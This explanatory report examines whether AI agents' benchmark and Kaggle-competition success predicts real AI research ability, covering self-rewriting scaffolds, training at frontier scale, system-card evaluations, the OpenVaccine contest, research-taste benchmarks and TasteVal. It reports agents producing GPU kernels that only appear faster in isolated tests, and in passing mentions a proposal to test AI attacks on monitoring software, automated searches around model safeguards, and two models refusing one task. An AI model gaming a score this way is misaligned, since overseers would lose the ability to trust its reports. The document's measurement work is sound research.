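The rewritten agents beat the original on every benchmark. Their lead over the human-built agent is large on ALE-Bench but about the size of the statistical error on MLE-bench, and the scores are practically equal on FML-bench. The large difference in the weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both rewritten agents found the same kind of improvement to the forecasting program every time, while the other two found something comparable at most once.

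A stronger model can also make the rewriting less useful. The final scaffold made no clear difference on MLE-bench when Anthropic's Fable 5 replaced Gemini 3 Flash, with a budget of $20 per run. The team also used the step-47 agent to run the outer loop, to test whether it produced better further improvements than the human-built agent. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better.

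All five researchers work at Weco, which built both the system and the human-built agent in the comparison. They used outside benchmarks for most of the tests and report the inconclusive results along with the good ones, but someone outside Weco should repeat the experiment before we put much weight on the exact gains.

### How far the gains carry over

Most of the changes AIDE² found are good general practice. The final agent keeps its prompts short by summarising earlier attempts. When at least 15% of a run's programs fail, it adds recent error messages to the prompt. It also tries five styles of solution, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and gives more attempts to the styles that have scored well. The researchers don't know which of these changes produced the gains.

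Shorter prompts should help with almost any long task, but the search method needs a score after each attempt to identify which style is working. Every task in the selection set and the four outside benchmarks had a score, so the experiment shows transfer from some scored tasks to others. It didn't test work where nobody can score an attempt, and the agent's main way of deciding what to try next wouldn't work there.

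In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) allow for a similar split in their models of AI progress, where AI systems might get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at broader, economically valuable work. They also consider that AI could become very good at certain kinds of optimisation while research remains limited by a lack of other kinds of algorithmic improvement.

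An agent that does well on one set of scored tasks may not do well on another. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 18 tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and learning from little data. Each task starts with a published research codebase and an established method, and the agent has 100 steps to improve on that method. The researchers tested six agents, all running on GPT-5.4. AIRA, which Toledo and colleagues developed on MLE-bench, came last. It had outscored AIDE on MLE-bench, but on FML-bench AIDE finished in the middle. A simple agent that keeps a change only if it improves the score came very close to first place.

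To isolate how each agent searches, FML-bench gives every agent the same code editor and the same program for running experiments. The parts it replaced may account for some of an agent's skill at Kaggle contests, so this comparison is weaker evidence against medals than it may seem. Still, the agents' ranking changed from one set of scored tasks to another, which is a reason to be careful about predicting research engineering from medals alone.

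### What one GPU and 24 hours leave out

FML-bench is closer to research than MLE-bench is, but it keeps one convenience of a competition that training a frontier model lacks. Each validation run must finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, so that an agent can do 100 of them.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 31 million GPU-hours on chips much faster than the A10 that MLE-bench provides. One attempt at all 75 of the benchmark's contests takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so Meta's GPU-hours would cover about 17,000 attempts. Testing a model can also take far more compute than a competition. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one measured portion of the automated search for ways around the model's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, more than a hundred times as many as one attempt at the full benchmark.

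At that scale, engineers have problems that never come up in a one-GPU contest. The first is fitting the model onto the machines. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An A10 GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters would take 34 A10s. Training also has to store the planned adjustment to each parameter and some running averages, which in a common set-up brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, enough to fill 270 A10s. Engineers have to divide both the model and the data among many chips and limit the time the chips spend waiting for one another.

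Engineers on a frontier run also have to write software that handles hardware failure, which a competitor can reasonably ignore. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours. At that scale, the software has to detect a failed machine, replace it and resume from a saved copy several times a day. Meta's rate was about one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, so an agent using one GPU for 24 hours would have about a 1 in 2,100 chance of an interruption.

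Recovery code can also have bugs, which are hard to find in a large codebase. Suppose the program that feeds text to the model goes back slightly too far after each restart, so the model trains on some passages twice. Training continues, and the measured error may even fall slightly because the model is predicting text it has already trained on. Weeks later, someone notices that the model reproduces passages from its training data. The cause could be the restart code, the filter that removes repeated passages or the data itself, and different teams may have written each part. In a competition, the agent has usually written all the code within the past day.

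The obvious way to test an explanation is to change one thing and run the training again. Competitors do this constantly, as Deotte did with his 850 experiments. When a training run takes months on thousands of GPUs, engineers test on smaller versions instead of repeating it, and estimate what will happen at full size. Their estimates can be wrong because some faults appear only with the full number of machines. Of RE-Bench's seven tasks, the one about predicting settings for a larger run comes closest to this kind of estimation. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments among the inputs that could hold AI research back even as models improve.

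Repeated attempts are one of the strongest advantages that agents have in competitions. The medal rate for o1-preview doubled when it had eight attempts at each contest. This advantage is weaker when each attempt costs tens of millions of dollars, because an engineer then has to get most things right the first time.

### Optimising and debugging in the system cards

AI companies test some of this directly and publish the results in system cards, documents released with new models that describe their abilities and risks. The two best-known sets of tests support different conclusions.

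Anthropic's set measures optimisation. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, lists six tasks in its "Internal AI research evaluation suite 1":

- making GPU kernels faster
- forecasting time series, which is also a common subject for Kaggle contests
- improving a language model's results on a text-based reinforcement-learning task
- speeding up the training of a small language model
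- training a simulated four-legged robot to move
- writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language

Anthropic tests its Claude models on optimisation problems that a program can score, and estimates how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. In its 2026 system cards, the models do better than people on problems that take a person between 8 and 40 hours, a large advance on the agents of 2024. Competition skill should help most with this kind of work because, as in a competition, the agent tries a change, gets a score, and tries again.

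OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests debugging with 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering. Each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected large training runs. The model gets the code and records from the failed or disappointing run and has to explain what went wrong. The problems include odd training measurements, unexplained drops in performance and subtle mistakes in code. Models have solved only a small share of them, including models reported on in 2026 system cards.

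The test is small, and OpenAI chose problems that had taken its staff at least a day to solve, so a low score doesn't mean that models are poor at everyday debugging. By mid-2026, agents could do the engineering for a whole research project. Still, the contrast with the optimisation results makes sense. In the debugging test, the model has to work out which of many possible causes would produce exactly these symptoms, often in a system it can't rerun, and it can't submit a guess and use the score to improve it.

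An agent can improve an optimisation score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this by having agents optimise GPU kernels in isolation, then putting the kernels into real training programs. They counted a kernel as a cheat if it appeared to be more than 2% faster in the isolated test but then crashed in training or lost over half of its speed-up. The original scaffold produced such kernels in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, although nobody had selected for this. The human-built agent did so in 39%. An engineer who relied on the isolated test would have missed these failures.

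The companies allow for these gaps in their overall judgements. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rates the model's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, another of its leading models, but "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". OpenAI places GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the smaller relatives of Astra, below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both judgements cover more than engineering, since research staff also decide which experiments are worth running.

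## Who chooses the question and the measure of success?

The host of a competition picks the question, gathers the data and fixes the metric before it starts, so competitors never have to decide what is worth predicting. In the melanoma contest, the host built a new image collection and looked for wrong labels. We can see more of this work in OpenVaccine, another contest in MLE-bench, because its organisers published their reasons for most of their choices.

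### The OpenVaccine contest

In OpenVaccine, a Kaggle competition that opened in September 2020, entrants had to predict how quickly each part of an RNA molecule breaks down. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions for making a protein, but mRNA reacts with water and falls apart. As a result, less mRNA is left after shipping and storage, and the body makes less protein after an injection.

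Many different RNA sequences code for the same protein, and some last longer than others. A program can search among them for a durable one, but it needs a model that predicts how fast each candidate will break down. *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing* (Wayment-Steele, Kladwang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is why the organisers chose the rate of breakdown as the quantity to predict. RNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, and it folds so that some nucleotides pair up. Earlier models assumed that a link in the chain breaks at a rate proportional to the chance that the nucleotide next to it is unpaired. The organisers suspected that this was too simple, since some natural RNAs have sequences and shapes that make them cut themselves.

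They also had to decide how finely to measure. A vaccine maker cares about the whole molecule, but the organisers' laboratory method measured individual links in short fragments. To connect the two, they treated the breakdown rate of a molecule with n nucleotides as the sum of the rates of its n − 1 links:

k = k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ₋₁

The molecule's half-life is then ln 2 / k. On the short molecules tested, the summed rates agreed well with the amount of RNA that remained intact, so predictions about short fragments could plausibly help with full-length vaccines.

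No suitable dataset existed, so the organisers made one. They asked for designs on Eterna, an online platform where volunteers design RNA molecules, and received 3,029 between March and June 2020. In the laboratory, they measured how the first 68 nucleotides of each design broke down under four conditions that speed up the process. They also measured how strongly each nucleotide reacted with a chemical probe, which reveals the molecule's folded shape. The probe gave a clearer signal than the breakdown measurements, so they included it as a control that a good model ought to be able to predict. Filtering out designs whose measurements were mostly noise left 2,218, but entrants also received the noisy designs, labelled as such.

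The metric covered the probe signal and breakdown under two of the four conditions. The score was the average of the root-mean-square errors for these three quantities, each computed over all nucleotides. The probe signal therefore carried the same weight as each breakdown measurement, although it doesn't measure breakdown. The organisers left the other two conditions out of the score because collecting those data again for the test set would have slowed the contest.

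The organisers took particular care over the test set. Eterna players had often submitted many small variations on one design, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training molecules in the test data. To avoid this, the organisers grouped similar sequences and drew the private test set mainly from the smallest groups. They also collected a second round of designs until three days before the contest opened, and did the laboratory work while entrants were competing. Nobody knew the answers for most of the private test set when the contest began. The new molecules were longer, with 102 nucleotides to predict instead of 68, to discourage models that worked at only one length.

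The contest closed on October 6 with 35,806 submissions from 1,636 teams. The top teams had nearly the same ranks on the public and private leaderboards. The organisers then tested the best two models on a task closer to their original concern, predicting the breakdown of 188 full-length mRNAs with a median length of 928 nucleotides. They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the measured order exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

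| Model | Contest error (lower is better) | Correlation on full-length mRNAs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear model | 0.473 | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees with the same inputs | 0.439 | 0.42 |
| First place | 0.342 | 0.43 |
| Second place | 0.343 | 0.48 |

The winner's contest error was 22% lower than the boosted trees', but on full-length molecules the two performed about equally well. The runner-up did better than the winner there, though with 188 molecules the difference could be chance. Measurement noise would allow a correlation of up to about 0.88, so all four models had a lot of room to improve. Entrants competed only on the contest error, and the organisers found out how much of the improvement carried over to full-length molecules.

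Wayment-Steele and colleagues conclude that the models are immediately useful for designing stable mRNA. Three of the researchers had a commercial stake in that field. They speculate that testing on separately collected data was important for producing models that generalise. They note that the contest used ordinary nucleotides, whereas mRNA vaccines contain chemically modified ones, and that these will need new data and new models.

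The entrants' contributions included new ways to represent the folded shape and extra training data made from random sequences. But they could assume that the quantity was worth predicting and that low error on this test set was a good measure of success.

### The same choices in language-model research

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has a new filter that discards badly written web pages from the training text, and a colleague asks whether it helps. The researcher first has to decide what "helps" means. The filter removes 30% of the text. If the company has text to spare, she can compare models trained on equal amounts, as in the experiment on repeated passages. If text is scarce, the model trained on filtered pages has to use 30% less text or read some pages twice, and the filter might lose a comparison it would otherwise win.

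She then needs a way to measure success. She could check how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen, but this favors the model trained on the same kind of pages, filtered or unfiltered, as the test text. Exam-style questions avoid this problem, but a filter that throws out chatty forum posts may raise exam scores while making the model worse at everyday conversation. She has to decide how much exam performance and conversation each matter, and check that the test questions don't appear in the training pages.

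Training a full-size model twice would cost too much, so she uses small ones. If the filtered model scores half a point higher, but two small models trained on identical text can differ by 0.4 points by chance, she needs more runs before she believes the result. The gain may still vanish in a larger model.

Once she has made these choices, she could turn them into a contest to train a given small model on a fixed amount of text and get the highest average score on her chosen tests. An agent could then try a hundred filters. If she had chosen only exam questions for the tests, the agent might well pick a filter that removes the forum posts.

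### How MLE-bench narrows the task further

Benchmark builders remove more of this work when they decide which contests to include. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished Kaggle contests. They dropped the community contests, which go through less rigorous vetting, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 of those, about one in eight, and at least two engineers from leading AI companies checked each contest they kept.

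Several of the researchers' criteria made the tasks clearer. The description had to be complete, with no major ambiguity that entrants could resolve only by reading the contest's forum. The researchers had to be able to compute the metric on their own machines. The training and test data had to come from the same distribution, meaning they differ only by chance, so that the researchers could make a new test set from the training data.

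These rules are sensible for a benchmark, because an agent's score on an ambiguous task depends partly on whether it happens to guess what the host meant. But they also exclude contests in which entrants have to work out the problem themselves or notice that the test data differ from the training data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they selected for clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and clear metrics, which AI researchers often have to supply themselves.

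OpenVaccine became a different task in MLE-bench. Under the benchmark's default rule, the new test set is a tenth of the original training data. It leaves out the longer molecules from the second round, so agents make predictions only for molecules of the same length as those they trained on.

This could make a medal much easier to win. During the contest, several leading teams built on the same public notebook. The unmodified notebook had an error of 0.249 on the public test set, which contained only the shorter molecules, and 0.361 on the private one, which contained mostly longer ones. The winner's private error was 0.342. If the agents' test set resembles the public one, an agent that matched the notebook would appear to beat the winner. Chan and colleagues report that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboards, so the effect may be smaller than one would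 expect from these numbers.

Even a fairly scored medal doesn't show whether an agent could have set up the contest. Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on open-ended AI systems, discussed this gap in a 2026 talk. Air Street Press' write-up of the talk, *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move that no human would have played. The rules of Go determine who has won, but on an open scientific question someone first has to decide what would count as progress. Researchers need tests other than competitions to measure that ability.

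### Comparing proposals with a year of papers

One option is to see whether AI systems propose the research that people go on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The team then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

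To compare ideas, the team used a language model to summarise each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. They used another model to judge whether a proposal and a paper agreed under each heading. Agreement counted for more under headings where papers rarely match. The score is the weighted share of the papers' entries that at least one proposal matched.

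Human-written papers rarely match each other by this standard either. When the team scored the 2026 papers against one another, they scored between 11% and 14%, depending on the area. The agents averaged 18% of that human level, or about 2% in absolute terms. On a separate measure of whether they cited the same literature, they reached 26% of the human level.

Agents matched the papers' problems much more often than their solutions. For example, some language models contain many sub-networks called experts but use only a few at a time, and they lose time when the program has to fetch an expert from slower memory. The method in one 2026 paper retrains the part of the model that selects experts, so that it favours those used recently. One agent identified the same problem but proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts to fetch in advance. Another agent proposed the paper's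 approach.

Some of this difference is expected, because an approach is more specific than a problem, and the human papers also matched each other less often on approaches. Relative to the human level, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still did worse on approaches than on problems, while Llama 4 Scout stayed at about a third of the human level on both.

Giving agents more information about the field barely changed how well they matched. Writing more proposals didn't help much either. For two of the models, the team increased the number of proposals from 300 to the number of papers in the area, up to 17 times more, but scores levelled off well below the human level.

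The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because people writing in summer 2026 could build on work from that spring, while the agents' library included nothing after December. Most of the models were also small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest models of 2026 might do considerably better.

### Choosing between two directions

Two other studies, which included stronger models, asked models to choose between options instead of writing their own. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) showed eight models the goal and results of each of 19 recent machine-learning papers. The models then chose between two next steps, one from the paper's own section on future work and the other from a similar paper. For a paper on agents that search biomedical papers, the options were to give the agents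 tools for following citations, which the paper itself had proposed, or to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

Trehan and Chopra made 80 such pairs and showed each in both orders, because language models often favour an option for its position. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. They chose the alternative both times in 15% to 36% of pairs. In the rest, their answer changed with the order.

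In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. Because they saw each pair in only one order, guessing would have given them 50%, and their result isn't comparable with the models' figures.

The authors' direction was closer in wording and topic to the project description in 80% of pairs. A program that always picked the more similar option would therefore have agreed with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did. So a high score on this task doesn't require any judgement about which research is worth doing.

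*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced researchers. Ten researchers gave scores from 1 to 5 to proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

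The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had scores that chance could explain. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. But the gap between the best model and the researchers is probably real.

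Each proposal responded to a motivating question, and the instructions asked raters not to focus on how well it answered that question. Baig and colleagues found from the models' written justifications that models focused on this anyway when two proposals responded to the same question, which caused some of their errors. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but a tendency to take the stated question as given would help in a competition and get in the way when judging whether a question is worth asking.

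The experts' preferences are an uncertain standard. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Sometimes one of them had misread the text. In other cases, they differed on whether a technique would work, or on how much weight to give importance, novelty and the chance of progress. The 77% figure applies to pairs that the team selected for a clear preference, and agreement on an ordinary pair would be lower.

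### Whether agreement means good judgement

All three studies score models by their agreement with people, but researchers can follow fashions and neglect good questions. A model with better judgement would sometimes disagree with them and lose points. Trehan and Chopra accept this and don't treat the authors' choices as correct.

To assess quality more directly, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 96 of the agents' proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout's proposals had matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. The highest-rated proposals came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had matched very few human ideas. They scored 47 out of 100 overall, compared with 49 for the human papers. Across these six models, agreement with researchers was a poor guide to quality.

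Zhong and colleagues nevertheless argue that a low match indicates poor taste, because reviewers had least confidence in the proposals that resembled no human paper. These proposals scored 26 points lower on expected success than papers that resembled no proposal, while the gap between proposals and papers that did match was 15 points. But in overall rating, the proposals trailed by 11 points in both groups. Reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their scores. In addition, published papers usually come from ideas that somebody has tried and found worth reporting, whereas nobody had tried the agents' ideas.

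To settle the matter, researchers would have to carry out the projects models prefer and the ones people prefer, then compare the results, because reviews of untested ideas can mislead. Zhong and colleagues mention earlier work in which experts rated model-written ideas above human ones, but the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out.

The existing studies suggest only that the models they tested can't yet stand in for an experienced researcher's preferences. Nobody has shown that the models' different choices lead to better research. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leading models on general tests of agents, but they did no better than chance on TASTE. At least in this small test, being good at tasks with a clear score didn't make the models good at choosing between projects.

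### Researchers who are given their question

A defender of medals could reply that many working researchers don't choose their questions either. A junior researcher often gets the question from a supervisor and the metric from a benchmark the whole field uses. The proposals in TASTE, for example, are based on 93 projects that full-time researchers pitched to the fellows in a four-month programme at Anthropic. If agents could do the fellows' work, they would automate a lot of research without choosing any of the projects. Air Street Press also notes that much of the progress in machine learning has come from people trying to raise scores on shared benchmarks.

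This reply is convincing when the assignment specifies both the goal and the measure of success. An engineer who has to make a GPU kernel faster without changing its output has a task much like a competition, so success at one is decent evidence about the other.

Most research assignments leave more decisions to the researcher. In the filter example, the colleague supplied the question, but the researcher still had to choose the comparison, the tests and the number of runs. One proposal in TASTE is to test whether an AI system gets better at attacking the software that monitors it if it can observe that software at work. The proposal includes a measure, the difference in how often attacks succeed. But the researcher still has to decide how strict the monitor should be, and if it blocks nearly everything, there will be little difference to measure.

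A researcher can also challenge the assignment. If the metric seems wrong, she can suggest another to her supervisor. An OpenVaccine entrant who thought the probe signal deserved less weight still had to optimise for it.

Someone also has to keep supplying the questions. If one senior researcher sets projects for nine junior ones, and agents take over all nine jobs, the group has automated most of its labour. It still depends on the senior researcher to decide what the agents should work on and to notice when a project is no longer worth continuing. Other kinds of test, such as withholding the metric or giving an agent a whole research question, are needed to measure how much of that work agents could take over.

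## How well do AI systems design experiments and judge results?

A competition ranks entries by score, and nobody has to explain why one entry beat another. A competitor who adds a new input variable, changes two settings and sees her score rise can keep all three changes. A researcher usually has to work out whether the gain was luck, which change produced it, and whether it would still appear in a much larger model.

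### One changed setting, five seeds

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether doubling the learning rate helps a small language model answer more test questions correctly. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. She trains one model at each rate. The model trained at the old rate scores 71.2%, and the one trained at the doubled rate scores 72.0%.

Some of that difference may be chance. The random seed, a number chosen before training, determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data, so a different seed produces a slightly different model. She therefore trains four more models at each rate, each with a new seed.

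| Learning rate | Scores with five seeds (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 71.2, 72.1, 70.9, 71.8, 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Doubled | 72.0, 71.0, 72.3, 71.4, 71.8 | 71.7 |

The gain has shrunk from 0.8 points to 0.2. Scores at the same rate have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.3 points. A gain of 0.2 could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 50 runs at each rate, and she may well decide that such a small gain isn't worth 90 more runs.

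If a researcher changed the learning rate and the batch size together, she couldn't tell which change mattered. To separate their effects, she would have to train models with neither change, each change alone, and both. With five seeds for each of these four setups, that would take 20 runs. Because larger models usually need lower learning rates, she would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes before recommending the new rate for a big training run.

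A competitor can skip most of this because a useless change barely hurts her final score. In research, a false finding also wastes the work of colleagues who build on it.

Chance can have much larger effects than in this example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks, which found that success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer screen, repeated one training procedure with five random seeds after drawing too strong a conclusion from less data. The five models made the intended click 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time.

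AI agents often skip these checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, reports that agents check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely check that the comparison was fair. It also reports that single-seed results are widespread. A scaffold can enforce better checks. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes one for spacecraft control problems that first measures how much scores vary between seeds. The scaffold then reruns the agent's best result with new seeds and credits an improvement only if the new average clearly exceeds that variation.

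### A Researcher that can't write code

Most tests of agents measure experiment design and coding together, so an agent that designs poor experiments may still do well if it codes quickly enough to try many of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents a benchmark built to separate the two skills. Jaffe and Sherburn, who both also worked on MLE-bench, count choosing problems as part of research taste, but they test only how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results once it has a problem.

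TasteVal divides the work between two agents, a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher is the model under test. It reads the task, describes an experiment in words, studies the results and decides what to try next. It can search the web and look at the training and validation data, but it can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for each experiment, then reports the numbers without suggesting explanations or next steps.

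Other language models keep the two roles separate. One rejects any description that contains code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another checks the Coder's reports for research advice and for test-set scores, which only the Coder may see. The Researcher sees validation scores and chooses one submission as its final answer.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published a similar, unused task. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text, with each language counting equally.

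In the sample exchange, the Researcher begins with a simple baseline that gives every language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, and filters nothing. The Zulu collection has only 12 million tokens, so the Coder has to repeat it more than four times. If the error on Zulu is then high, the cause could be the repetition, or the raw pages could be full of spam. The Researcher might cut the number of repeats in one experiment and filter the pages in another, and each experiment uses up some of its budget.

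That budget is 40 hours on one H100, a GPU far more powerful than the A10 in MLE-bench. Only time when the GPU is busy counts, so the Researcher can think without using up the budget, within an overall limit of 120 hours. It runs one experiment at a time.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget as the models, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task.

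### How to compare a model with an expert

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, s:

compute multiplier = (expert's GPU-hours to reach s) / (model's GPU-hours to reach s).

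The side with the lower final score counts as having used its full 40 hours. If a model ends at a score that the expert passed after ten hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Very weak models never get near the expert's scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with a reference of roughly its own generation (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5) and convert the result into expert units. They average over runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so that twice as fast and half as fast cancel out.

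A second measure, the performance multiplier, places the model's final score on a scale where 0 is the score of a weak starting solution and 1 is the expert's final score. It does not take speed into account.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
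| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

An early version of o1 led MLE-bench when the benchmark launched, but on TasteVal, o1 needed its full 40 hours to get as far as the experts did in about three. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' GPU time, and its whole interval lies above 1, the point of parity with the experts. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 include 1, so those two may or may not be better than the experts.

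The result for Opus 5.5 is impressive because the scoring favours the humans. Each human score is the best of at least two attempts, while a model's score is the average of all its runs. Opus 5.5 also cost $282 per run, including the GPU and all the other agents, compared with $9,123 for an expert. However, the experts could not use AI assistance, although many researchers now do. The checking model also rejected more than five of an expert's descriptions per run, usually for being too vague, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no GPU time, so they probably frustrated the experts more than they lowered their scores.

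The size of the lead is uncertain because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one task, so their figures are based on the other seven. Scoring every model on just those seven leaves Opus 5.5 at 2.25.

Splitting the work between two agents could also have disadvantaged the models, since the Researcher can't look at the code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it had a separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone, it trained about three times as many models but scored its work half as often.

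A competition medal doesn't isolate skill at designing experiments and judging results, because an agent can win one by running a standard recipe hundreds of times. In TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run in the Researcher role, and the experts proposed 49. With so few attempts, the choice of experiments matters more. The strongest models also chose their final submissions well, which older agents on MLE-bench often failed to do.

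### Faster progress on one measure than on the other

Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. This acceleration is fairly robust to different assumptions, and it appears in 82% of the resampled datasets even when the two newest models are excluded. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score.

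Final scores show no such acceleration. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, and a statistical test found no significant break in this trend.

The two measures can diverge because progress usually slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 12 hours and 1.0 after 40. An older model finishes at 0.9 after 40 hours. The expert reached that score in 12, so the model's compute multiplier is 12/40, or 0.3. A newer model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2. It finishes at 1.1. The newer model's final score is only 22% higher, but its compute multiplier is nearly seven times as high.

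Steady gains in final scores can therefore become accelerating gains when measured in compute, as models reach the stage where each extra point takes many hours. This may explain some of the change since December 2025.

Which measure matters more depends on the question. A company short of GPUs benefits a great deal from getting the same result in half the time, but the multiplier only applies to experiments that one person or model runs in sequence. TasteVal doesn't measure how well a model would plan the thousands of experiments that a company can run side by side. The final scores are more relevant to whether models get results that experts can't, and Opus 5.5 finished just 14% above the experts.

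### When the score is hidden

In the main tests, every submission gets a validation score that is a good guide to the final score. To find out how much the models relied on it, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the validation set, the validation scores or the scoring program. In the instructions, they told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how to compute it.

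| Model | Compute multiplier with the metric | Without the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both models' multipliers fell by at least half, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the metric, so the figures for the models without it understate how well they would compare with experts who also lacked it.

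In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Claude Opus 5 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its own training data, and the results often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a good stand-in for a hidden measure is part of a competition host's job, and the newer model was better at it.

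Hiding the score hurt the models' results far less than it should have if they could only chase a visible score. Without the metric, Claude Opus 5 still did about four times as well as Claude Opus 4.5 did with it. But the hidden versions leave out some of the hard work of research. Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problem, and they wrote the instructions clearly enough that success wouldn't depend on a lucky guess about the score, so the models didn't have to define success themselves, as some researchers do.

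### What the experts did better

In the best human runs, the experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude from the transcripts they read that the models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant.

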